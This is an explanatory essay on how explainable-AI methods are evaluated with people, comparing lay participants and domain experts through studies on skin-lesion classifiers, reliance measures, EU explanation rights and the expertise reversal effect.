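# Lay Participants or Domain Experts: Who Should Evaluate Explainable AI

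## How AI explanations are tested on people, and on whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that explain why a model gave a particular output. Deep neural networks, now widely used to classify images and text, compute their outputs from millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why a network gave an output by reading those parameters directly. An explanation should help the person who receives the output decide whether to accept it, reject it or look again. Whether it helps depends partly on that person, so researchers run user studies, in which they show participants a model's outputs with explanations and record what the participants understand, what they decide or what they think of the explanations. The participants may be members of the public or professionals in the field where the system will be used. Members of the public are cheaper and easier to recruit, but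 researchers disagree about which group a study needs.

A skin-lesion classifier is a convenient example because both lay people and clinicians have a use for one. The model takes a photograph of a mole and labels it as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or nevus (a harmless mole), usually with a confidence score. Clinicians already use several AI tools with US regulatory approval for skin conditions, and members of the public can get predictions about their own skin from AI-powered search engines, as Zewe (2026) reported in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

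### Four explanations of one mole

Suppose the model has labelled a mole a melanoma. Developers commonly attach one of four kinds of explanation to such a label.

Feature scores rate properties of the lesion that a reader can name. Doctors look for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser, and the system in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) gives a numerical score for each of the first three. The model that Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* also computes its label from its scores, which estimate 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", from 0 to 1. A user who thinks a score is wrong can move a slider and see whether the label changes.

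A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the label. The usual method is Grad-CAM. A deep layer of the network produces a set of coarse maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly it raises the score for "melanoma", adds the maps together and overlays the total on the photograph. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of such maps, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. The review repeats a standing objection that the maps show which parts of an image the model used but not how it used them. A red patch on the edge of the mole could mean that the model reacted to a ragged border, a colour, or a hair lying across the skin.

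Similar cases are archive photographs that resemble the new one. In the version that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, every retrieved photograph has the label that the model predicted for the new one. If the model labels a user's mole a melanoma, the user sees only melanomas, even though a harmless mole might look just like theirs.

Written reasons explain a prediction in sentences, such as "the two halves do not match" or "the border is uneven." Xu and colleagues had a separate language model, GPT-4V, write these reasons around the classifier's prediction. Reasons produced this way can be plausible, meaning convincing to the reader, without being faithful, meaning accurate about what the classifier did. A fluent paragraph about uneven borders may be highly plausible even if borders played no part in the classifier's computation.

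How much people learn from any of these explanations depends on what they already know. *SketchXplain* (2026), which turns explanations into line drawings, describes the melanoma criteria as "lay-accessible". Its researchers nevertheless left out a timed quantitative test on skin lesions because they judged that people would first need substantial training in the criteria, which dermatologists already have.

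### Three levels of evaluation

Most studies classify their evaluations using the scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that the field judged explanations by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of test, from the most specific, which takes the most resources, to the most general, which takes the fewest.

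In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task. For the skin model, dermatologists would diagnose lesions with its help, and the researchers would count errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shorter or partial version of the task, since more experts will agree to take part if it takes less time. Their baseline is how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task, a comparison that few of the studies discussed below make.

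Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task that tries to "maintain the essence of the target application". The two authors allow lay participants here, partly for practical reasons. The target community may be hard to reach, while lay people are more numerous and don't have to be paid a specialist's rate. There is also a scientific reason, which is that some questions concern explanations in general. If researchers want to know which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure, an abstract task works better than a clinic because they can hold its complexity constant. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change in the mole for the model to call it a nevus (counterfactual simulation). Some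 researchers invent the whole domain. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) list studies in which participants recommended medicines to aliens. Such tasks give no participant an advantage and remove many confounding factors, though the survey warns that the results may not carry over to real applications.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It scores explanations with a formula, such as a count of the features an explanation mentions, where fewer is better. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once tests with people have shown that the class of model is understandable, and also when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

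Their governing principle, that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution", is hard to dispute. However, the scheme has a weakness that matters for choosing participants, because moving from the first level to the second usually changes both the person and the task. Furby and colleagues, for example, asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin lesions, and called this application-grounded. They asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play Blackjack with an AI adviser, and called this human-grounded. The accuracy of the AI also differed. It was right on 70% of the lesions in the study, while the two card-playing models scored about 99% and 81% in testing. If the clinicians had used explanations differently from the card players, the design could not have shown whether the cause was their expertise, the task or the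 quality of the advice. Xu and colleagues also gave lay people and physicians different tasks, and they say that their two studies are "not directly comparable". Changing the task matters in itself, because results from a simplified task can mislead about the real one, whoever performs it.

The scheme also has no obvious place for a lay person doing a real task, such as someone who photographs a mole at home and asks an app about it. One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of application-grounded work is a homework-hint system, which researchers judge by whether students then do better on a test. The students are the system's intended users, but they are hardly experts.

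### Experts in what?

"Lay participant" and "domain expert" describe what a person knows. A lay participant has no professional training in the domain of the decision. A domain expert has training and practice in making the decision that the AI supports, as a dermatologist has in judging moles. An AI expert has training in machine learning but may know nothing about dermatology. "Intended user" and "affected person" describe a person's role in relation to the system. The intended user will use the explanation once the system is in service, and the affected person is the person the decision is about.

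A person's expertise does not determine their role. In a clinic, the dermatologist is a domain expert and the intended user, while the patient is the affected person. A person using the phone app is a lay person, the intended user and the affected person. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious mole on her own arm is both a domain expert and an affected person, and if she helped develop the model, she may also have some AI expertise.

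In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier ways of classifying people who use AI explanations. A category such as "model consumer" includes both doctors and patients, who need quite different explanations, and a single scale from novice to expert leaves out what people learn by living with a condition. The paper proposes describing a person's knowledge by its type and its context. The type may be formal (from textbooks and courses), instrumental (from practice) or personal (from lived experience), and the context may be machine learning, the domain of the data, or the wider social setting. On this account, a patient who has had several moles removed lacks formal medical knowledge but knows things about the domain that a first-year medical student does not.

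The label "non-expert" can mislead readers when it doesn't specify a field. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of a tool for teaching people how language models work, used it for people without formal training in AI, so a practising dermatologist could have qualified. The label suited that study because participants were learning about AI, but it would be a mistake to apply the results to lay people in medicine. Studies also rely on recruits to describe their own backgrounds, and some do so untruthfully. The researchers excluded four people who had submitted the opening survey repeatedly, changing their stated AI background until they passed the screening.

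### What studies measure

The outcomes fall into four groups, and a result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Comprehension is what a participant understands about the model, and it is usually tested by forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output. In *CoAX* (2026), 335 people recruited through Prolific, an online recruitment service, predicted which of two labels an AI would give. Another 165 recruits were excluded because they failed a comprehension check on the instructions. One group never saw explanations, and the others saw one of two kinds of feature score. In each of two sessions, they practised on ten cases with feedback, then completed 18 test cases with the explanation and 18 without it. The correct answer is whatever label the AI gives, even if that label is wrong, so a participant scores a point for predicting that a skin-lesion model will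 label a harmless mole a melanoma.

Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct, which here means that they match the true diagnosis. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 16 of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured it. A hospital would probably ask about this outcome first, but participants who behave very differently can have the same accuracy. If the AI labels eight of ten moles correctly, a participant who accepts every label gets eight right. A participant who catches both of the AI's errors but wrongly overrules two of its correct labels also gets eight right.

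Measures of reliance distinguish these two participants. The simplest measures are how often participants agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, whether or not the AI was right. Overreliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. The first participant above overrelied both times the AI was wrong. The second never overrelied, but underrelied on two of the eight occasions when the AI was right.

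Even this leaves an ambiguity. Suppose a participant privately thinks a nevus is a melanoma, and the AI then makes the same mistake. The traditional count treats the wrong final answer as overreliance, though the AI may have changed nothing. Most studies therefore record a decision before the advice and another after it: 20 of the 22 in the review by Raees and Papangelis did so. With both decisions in hand, researchers can compute a pair of ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

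- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

A good explanation should raise both. One that merely makes the AI more persuasive would raise the first and lower the second.

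Finally, participants can rate how clear, useful or trustworthy an explanation is. Ratings are quick to collect, which matters with busy professionals. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians. They preferred a written report with a box drawn around the suspicious region to the other forms of explanation offered, and half of them trusted false AI diagnoses. Ratings mostly measure plausibility, and Müller notes that heat maps have often raised people's stated trust in an AI without improving how well the person and the AI perform together.

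Whatever the outcome, a study has to isolate what the explanation added. The explanation effect is the change in an outcome when an explanation is added to the AI's prediction, compared with the prediction alone. For decision accuracy:

explanation effect = accuracy with prediction and explanation − accuracy with prediction only

A study that compares people who have the whole system with people who have no AI cannot show what the explanation adds. If doctors are right about 70% of moles unaided, 80% with the AI's label, and 80% with the label and a heat map, the ten-point gain comes from the label. An earlier review by Schemmer and colleagues, which Müller summarises, found that people with explained AI did better than people without AI, but no better than people with AI and no explanation.

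*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a melanoma study, published by Chanda and colleagues in 2024, in which clinicians diagnosed the same 15 lesion images three times. They worked without AI in the first round, saw the AI's label and its known error rates in the second, and also saw text and heat-map explanations in the third. The effect of the explanations is the difference between the second and third rounds. Because every clinician went through the rounds in the same order, some of that difference could come from simply looking at the images again. A separate group that got only the label in the third round would have shown how much. Comprehension tests ask participants to guess the AI's label, so they use a baseline group that sees the input without the label or an explanation, as in *CoAX*.

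Many studies of heat maps have no baseline condition without them. Of the 68 studies Müller reviewed, 47 had one, and most of the others compared one kind of map or explanation with another. Among the 47, 55.3% reported some benefit, 29.8% some harm and 70.2% some null result. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes. With null results this common, a study that finds one heat map better than another has not shown that either is better than no heat map.

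### Whom researchers recruit

Most papers on explainable AI appear not to include a study with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had terms there that suggested an evaluation with people. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

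That percentage is best read as a lower bound. The filter would have missed any paper that describes its user study only in the body of the text, and Müller, searching for a different purpose, found that abstracts often fail to mention user studies. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five evaluated with users. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise their own figure only to 7%. The true share is uncertain, but by either survey's count a large majority of papers offer no evidence from people. The 128 studies were also often vague about their participants. Thirteen didn't say how many they had, many used college students, and some had only two or three domain experts.

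Among papers that run experiments, the balance of lay people and experts depends heavily on which part of the literature a reviewer examines. Raees and Papangelis counted peer-reviewed papers since 2018 that objectively measured appropriate reliance on AI advice, whether or not the studies involved explanations. Of the 22 they found, 20 used lay users or crowd workers. The average study had about 309 participants. Half of the papers acknowledged as a limitation that they used lay people or tasks remote from the participants' expertise.

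Müller reviewed 68 studies from 52 publications that measured how heat maps affected performance on image tasks, and excluded studies that collected only ratings. At least 61.8% of the studies used lay people. Six studies (8.8%) used domain experts, 5.9% used AI experts, and 7.4% used people with a technical background. The remaining 16.2% did not describe their participants, who were presumably also lay people. Most of the studies did not need domain experts, because 69.1% took their pictures from general collections of everyday things, such as dogs and lighthouses, which no profession specialises in recognising. Only 11.8% used images that specialists normally classify.

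In healthcare, by contrast, 75 of the 82 user studies covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) mainly involved people with formal medical knowledge, a group that includes students and residents. All 82 studies were peer-reviewed, and in each one people assessed explanations of health-related predictions made by a working AI model. These counts cannot show how rare lay samples are in medical XAI, because the reviewers had already excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task, such as people with no medical background judging breast cancer predictions. The review does show how small studies become when researchers require relevant knowledge. The studies had a mean of 34.5 users, about a ninth of the figure in the reliance experiments, and half of the purely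 quantitative ones had 16 participants or fewer.

Experts can be hard to recruit for reasons besides money and busy schedules. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) recruited eight specialists who score sleep recordings. Many others declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that they would be giving away their expert knowledge. Studies of patients are even rarer. Of the 82 healthcare studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found three that examined how people with experience of a particular condition dealt with the explanations.

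## The case for testing with lay participants

Lay participants cost less than professionals, but cost is not the only argument for using them. Some researchers also hold that a study with members of the public can be enough in principle, even when professionals will use the system. Few papers set this argument out in full, though a good deal of practice depends on it. It has three premises:

1. A good explanation is simple enough for a general audience.
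2. Whatever lay people can follow, experts can follow too.
3. Explanations succeed or fail because of limits on attention and memory that everyone shares.

If all three are true, an explanation that works for the public will also work for dermatologists, so researchers can test it without taking dermatologists away from their patients.

These arguments are reasonable. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", which doesn't require that human to be an expert. Experts know the ordinary reader's vocabulary as well as their own, and a medical degree doesn't improve attention or memory. Experts may also know little about the models being explained, since few dermatologists, for example, have studied machine learning. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites recent findings that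 domain experts with little knowledge of machine learning struggle to understand and use AI explanations, as other end users do. If a chart confuses the public because its numbers are unexplained, it may well confuse a doctor too.

The word "simple" covers two different claims. The first is that there is a duty to give people affected by a decision an account of it that they can understand. If that is the claim, lay people are the right participants because they are the audience, and no result has to transfer to anyone else. The second is a claim about design, that simple explanations are better for every user, including specialists. A lay study can support that claim only if its results carry over to specialists, which the other two premises are supposed to guarantee. Evidence for the duty is often good, but it doesn't support the claim about design.

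### Explanations owed to the people affected

European law supports the duty. In the leading case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not supplied this information, and the court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the EU's Court of Justice what the firm had to do in practice.

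The Court of Justice summarised its judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22 in the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A firm that pleads trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The judgment, as quoted in the commentary *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, calls for a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

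This standard depends on what the customer can understand. An explanation fails if the customer can't follow it, even if every credit analyst finds it clear. A firm testing its explanations against the ruling therefore needs participants like the customer rather than analysts.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on an AI system's output. Under *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the system is one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Medical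 devices come under a different annex, so a patient could not usually invoke Article 86 over a hospital's skin-lesion classifier. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

The Act treats deployers, the organisations that use these systems, quite differently. *Article 13*, also published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers" and cover topics such as accuracy, robustness, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance on particular groups of people. A bank could hardly run a loan system responsibly without this information, most of which is of little use to an applicant. Because the Act sets a different standard of clarity for each audience, a study with the public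 bears on the duty in Article 86 but has little to do with the one in Article 13.

The two articles also apply from different dates. Amendments made in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were late, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can demand under it before December 2027.

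Lay participants are therefore the right people for testing whether an explanation meets this duty, but two cautions apply. First, researchers routinely screen out participants who have trouble with a study's instructions. In *CoAX*, such a check removed 165 of 500 recruits. Screening is sensible when comparing two kinds of explanation among people who understand the task, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of whether refused customers can understand their refusals, because the people who fail the check may be the least able to follow the explanation. Second, online recruits have nothing at stake. Someone paid a small fee to read about a stranger's phone contract may read less carefully than the customer would, or think about it more clearly.

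The second caution is that the words "actually applied" in the ruling require an explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible. Lay participants would accept a clear explanation about unpaid bills even if the score really depended on the customer's postcode. Checking faithfulness requires access to the model and someone who knows how to test it.

### Lay people as the intended users

Lay people are sometimes both the users of a system and the people it affects. Online shoppers, for example, have to decide which product reviews to believe, and no profession does this for them. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, designed explanations for a system that labels reviews as genuine or fake. They first interviewed ten people and asked them to think aloud while judging reviews. The interviewees talked about whether a review gave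 details of real experience, whether its story was coherent, and what its writer seemed to want. The researchers turned these cues into a template, which ChatGPT used to classify each review and give reasons in plain language.

They then recruited 166 online shoppers through Prolific, 93% of whom read reviews before most purchases. Each participant saw six reviews. Each review appeared beside the plain-language reasons and a more conventional explanation, which used colours to highlight the words that had most influenced a different classifier. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (plain language much better). They preferred plain language on every measure, with averages of 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. Many participants found the highlighting arbitrary, and one complained of not understanding the reason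 "between all that highlight".

The shoppers in the study were suitable participants because they were the kind of people the system is for. The interviewees were less representative, since all ten had university degrees and several worked or studied in computing. The study's measures are a bigger problem. Scores for satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so participants were probably expressing one general preference rather than six separate judgements. The study did not record whether the explanations helped shoppers spot fakes. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not test whether shoppers would have believed equally fluent reasons for a wrong label. This is a concern because the researchers wrote the template to match how people reason about reviews, without trying to reproduce the classifier's logic.

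None of these gaps comes from using lay people. Professional fraud investigators who gave the same ratings would have left the same gaps. The 166 shoppers could have filled the most important one by labelling the reviews themselves, with some wrong AI labels mixed in.

### What large lay experiments found about simplicity

The claim that simple explanations are better for everyone needs a different kind of evidence, and people usually look for it in two sets of experiments with lay participants from the late 2010s. Until then, most studies had compared a new method with a competing one. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) argued that such comparisons rarely identify which properties of an explanation matter in which contexts, so their results are hard to generalise.

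Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, therefore varied the properties themselves. Their explanations were sets of if-then rules about imaginary aliens, with one version about food and another about medicine. The rules varied in length, in how often they repeated terms, and in whether they introduced new concepts, much as a rule might define "feverish" as "hot and sweating" for use in other rules. In three tasks, participants worked out the answer that the rules gave, checked a proposed answer, and judged whether a change to the facts would change the answer. New concepts burdened participants more than repeated terms did, most visibly in the time they took. The preprint, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), reports effects that were consistent across tasks, measures and domains, and suggests that "there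 may exist some common design principles for explanation systems".

These experiments are the best support for the premise about shared mental limits, but they showed consistency across tasks and topics, not across kinds of people. The participants were crowd workers reasoning about an invented subject, so the results show how people cope with unfamiliar concepts, whereas a dermatologist reading about moles mostly deals with familiar ones.

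Doshi-Velez and Kim, who both worked on the alien experiments, had already noted this difficulty in their 2017 paper. They listed the user's expertise among the factors likely to change what a person needs from an explanation, because experience affects a person's "cognitive chunks", the units into which people group information. A lay reader may have to hold "asymmetrical", "uneven border" and "several colours" in mind as three separate items, while a dermatologist sees one familiar pattern. Even if both can hold the same number of chunks, the dermatologist may be able to take in much more information. Spelling everything out may even hinder the expert, an effect that educational psychologists call expertise reversal.

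The other set of experiments tested whether simple, visible models lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) preregistered their hypotheses and ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They chose lay people because many lay people might use machine-learning models or be affected by them, and they chose the pricing of New York apartments because many people have thought about buying a home.

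The first experiment recruited 1,250 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The model predicted apartment prices using linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half could see the weights and half saw only a black box. That made four conditions of about 250 people each, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between those four conditions had to come from how the model was presented.

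After practicing on ten apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting what it would do. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than the other groups did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who had only the black box.

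The later experiments investigated why. The second used prices scaled down to typical American levels and gave much the same results, which ruled out Manhattan prices as the cause. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who were shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. Perhaps they had noticed the extra bathrooms before the weights took up their attention. The fourth experiment tested this idea by adding a note that pointed out unusual apartments. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared, which suggests that the display had given people too much to look at.

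This sequence of experiments shows why lay participants are useful. Each experiment followed up a surprise in an earlier one, and each needed hundreds of new people. Payments to participants in the first came to $3,125, at $2.50 each. Eight specialists agreed to take part in the sleep study described above, too few to put even two in each of the first experiment's five conditions. Large samples also make small effects easier to detect.

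The results, however, suggest that simplicity is not a sufficient standard. The two-feature model with visible weights was about as simple as a model can be. People understood it better than the alternatives, but they did not use it better. If better understanding does not lead to better decisions even among lay people, a test of comprehension cannot replace a test of decisions in any group.

Both sets of experiments are dated, because they used short rules and linear regressions, while many current explanations are heat maps or paragraphs written by language models. Later work further complicates the case for simplicity. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people online on four kinds of explanation. For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and another about something it left open. A list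 of feature importances and a plot of the model's decision boundary were the easiest to understand but also the most misleading, because people read into them things they did not contain, and those who did so tended to be overconfident.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have altered the result, showed the opposite pattern. People found them harder to understand but were less often misled by them. This also matters for the legal duty, because the Court of Justice suggested similar information in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A firm that tested only whether customers understood its explanations might replace the counterfactual with something clearer that misled them more.

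Some evidence also suggests that a general audience doesn't need a single simple account. Zhang and colleagues divided 60 participants without AI expertise into three equal groups and gave them all standard explanations of image classifiers, including heat maps. One group could then question a chatbot that the researchers had trained to discuss such explanations, another could question an ordinary chatbot, and the third read background material. The group with the trained chatbot gained the most in understanding and in the ability to pick the best of several AI models from the explanations alone. Twenty people per group is a small sample, but if readers can ask for the information they lack, designers have less reason to simplify every explanation for the least informed reader.

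### Does what works for lay people work for experts?

The premise that experts can understand any explanation that lay people understand is plausible. Exceptions are rare and occur mostly where a profession has given an everyday word a technical meaning. Many lay readers take "acute" to mean severe, while doctors use it to mean that something came on suddenly, so both may find a sentence clear and come away with different beliefs.

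An explanation can be equally clear to lay people and experts but less useful to the experts. Suppose the skin-lesion app displays the message, "This mole may be a melanoma, because its border is uneven and it has several colours." This helps someone at home, who learns what to look at and has a reason to see a doctor. A dermatologist understands the message just as well but learns almost nothing from it, because she noticed the border and the colours before she looked at the screen. She may want to know whether the model would have given the same result without the hair lying across the lesion, or how often it is wrong about moles on the soles of the feet. The app's designers may well have left out such information because lay testers found it confusing.

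So the argument fails because lay results aren't enough, even when experts can follow the explanation. A lay study can show that an explanation is clear, but not that it contains what a professional needs, because lay participants don't know what is missing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, though they tested thousands of lay participants, similarly note that the approach that works best for a regulator asking why someone was refused a loan may not suit a data scientist debugging the model or a manager making a business decision with it.

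A more modest case for lay testing is that it can catch problems early, even if success with lay people proves little about experts. If members of the public can't make sense of an explanation, its designers can fix it before taking up the time of a dozen specialists who were hard to recruit. This is sound practical advice, because many flaws in a first version, such as an unlabelled axis or a score that may or may not be a percentage, will confuse anybody.

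The original premise was that if lay people can follow an explanation, experts can too. But the reply meant to defend it depends on the converse, that if lay people *can't* follow an explanation, experts can't either, and that is often false. The skin model that Furby and colleagues tested reported concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which a dermatologist would already know but a lay participant might not understand at all. Similarly, an estate agent might immediately spot a flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms, even on a cluttered screen, so the failure that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in lay people might not occur among estate agents.

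A failed lay test is therefore a useful warning only when its cause would also affect experts. Researchers can often check this with little effort by adding plain definitions of the technical terms and running the test again with new participants. If the new participants succeed, the vocabulary was the obstacle, and specialists probably never had the problem. If they still fail, the designers should look at the layout, the numbers and the amount of information on the screen before showing the explanation to a specialist.

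## The case for testing with domain experts

Many researchers hold that no lay study, however large, can determine whether an explanation helps a professional. They argue that an explanation in a clinic or a fraud department is there to improve a decision. Whether it does so depends on what the decision-maker would have done without it, which in turn depends on training and experience that lay participants lack. The only adequate test, in their view, is to give the explanation to people who make the decision for a living and see whether they decide better. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, write that "proxy users do not reflect how expert users would use explanations". Lai and colleagues similarly say that, ideally, radiologists would take part in studies of radiology and judges in studies of judging.

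The argument rests on a psychological claim, that people who know a subject use an explanation differently from people who don't.

### How prior knowledge changes the use of an explanation

Suppose a dermatologist and a layperson look at the same mole. A model classifies it as a melanoma and produces a heat map with a red patch on the lower edge.

The dermatologist has probably formed a view of the mole before she reads the label. Professionals often describe this themselves. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. When they saw a chart of the blood values behind one prediction, ten said it agreed with their own judgement. One said it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance".

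The expert then checks the explanation against her own view, and what she sees in it depends on how she has learned to sort cases. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) summarises a classic study of problem-solving in which experts grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, while novices grouped them by the objects mentioned in the question. Where a lay person sees a red patch on an edge, a dermatologist may see a particular pigment pattern, or just a hair. If the explanation conflicts with her view, she has to work out whether she or the model is wrong, and she may misjudge this. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites earlier findings that experts tend to dismiss AI advice even when ignoring it may make their decisions worse.

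She also notices what the explanation leaves out, such as whether the mole has changed. The model had one photograph, but the patient may have told her that the mole appeared two months ago, and she can compare it with others on the patient's back.

Lay participants can do little of this. They have no prior view of the mole and no other evidence about it, so they may form their belief from the explanation, and they have no way to notice if the label is wrong.

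Lay people show a similar pattern when they know more about some questions than others. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants without expertise in the subject judged whether an AI's answers were correct. On questions they said they knew how to solve, they were most accurate when they saw the answer alone. On questions they were unsure about, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning than with the other kinds of explanation.

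If this account is right, lay studies and expert studies measure different things even when participants see the same screen. Researchers mostly learn from lay participants what people come to believe from an explanation, and from experts whether it changes a belief they already hold. An explanation could be very effective at forming new beliefs but hardly change existing ones.

Experts process familiar material faster and more accurately than novices, but they lose this advantage in unfamiliar domains, according to the research reviewed in *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022). The format of an explanation can be unfamiliar too. Six of the 15 professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed at first mistook a table of three separate what-if scenarios for three readings over time. Lay testers might well have caught that problem.

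### The expertise reversal effect

The expertise reversal effect, mentioned earlier, suggests that an explanation might even hinder experts. In *The expertise reversal effect*, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed research on teaching techniques that work very well with inexperienced learners but lose their value, or do harm, with more experienced ones.

The usual explanation for the effect is that working memory has limited capacity. A beginner who has to search for each step of a solution uses up that capacity, so step-by-step guidance helps. A more advanced learner already has the steps in long-term memory, so the guidance is redundant. But it is hard to ignore, and comparing it with what they know takes up capacity they could have used on the problem.

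Chartered College's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment that illustrates this. Some readers received extracts from a Shakespeare play in the original, and others received the same extracts with a modern translation and notes on every line. Novices learned better with the notes. Shakespeare experts did better without them, and those who had notes reported a heavier mental load because they could not help checking each note against their own interpretation. The dermatologist likewise checks a heat map against her own interpretation.

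The effect has a solid record in education. Researchers have replicated it with participants from young children to undergraduates. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues that drew on 60 studies with almost 6,000 learners.

The expertise reversal effect carries over to AI explanations only in part. In this research, "expertise" usually means knowing somewhat more than other learners about a narrow task, as Chartered College points out, which is much less than professional skill. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), the "experts" were students who had read an introduction to statistics with extra examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared only when the 93 students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, not when they had to remember it.

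AI explanations also have a different purpose from worked examples. A worked example teaches a method, and a person who knows the method no longer needs the example. An AI explanation can also contain information about the model that even a skilled professional lacks. For instance, a dermatologist could not know without help that the model had relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

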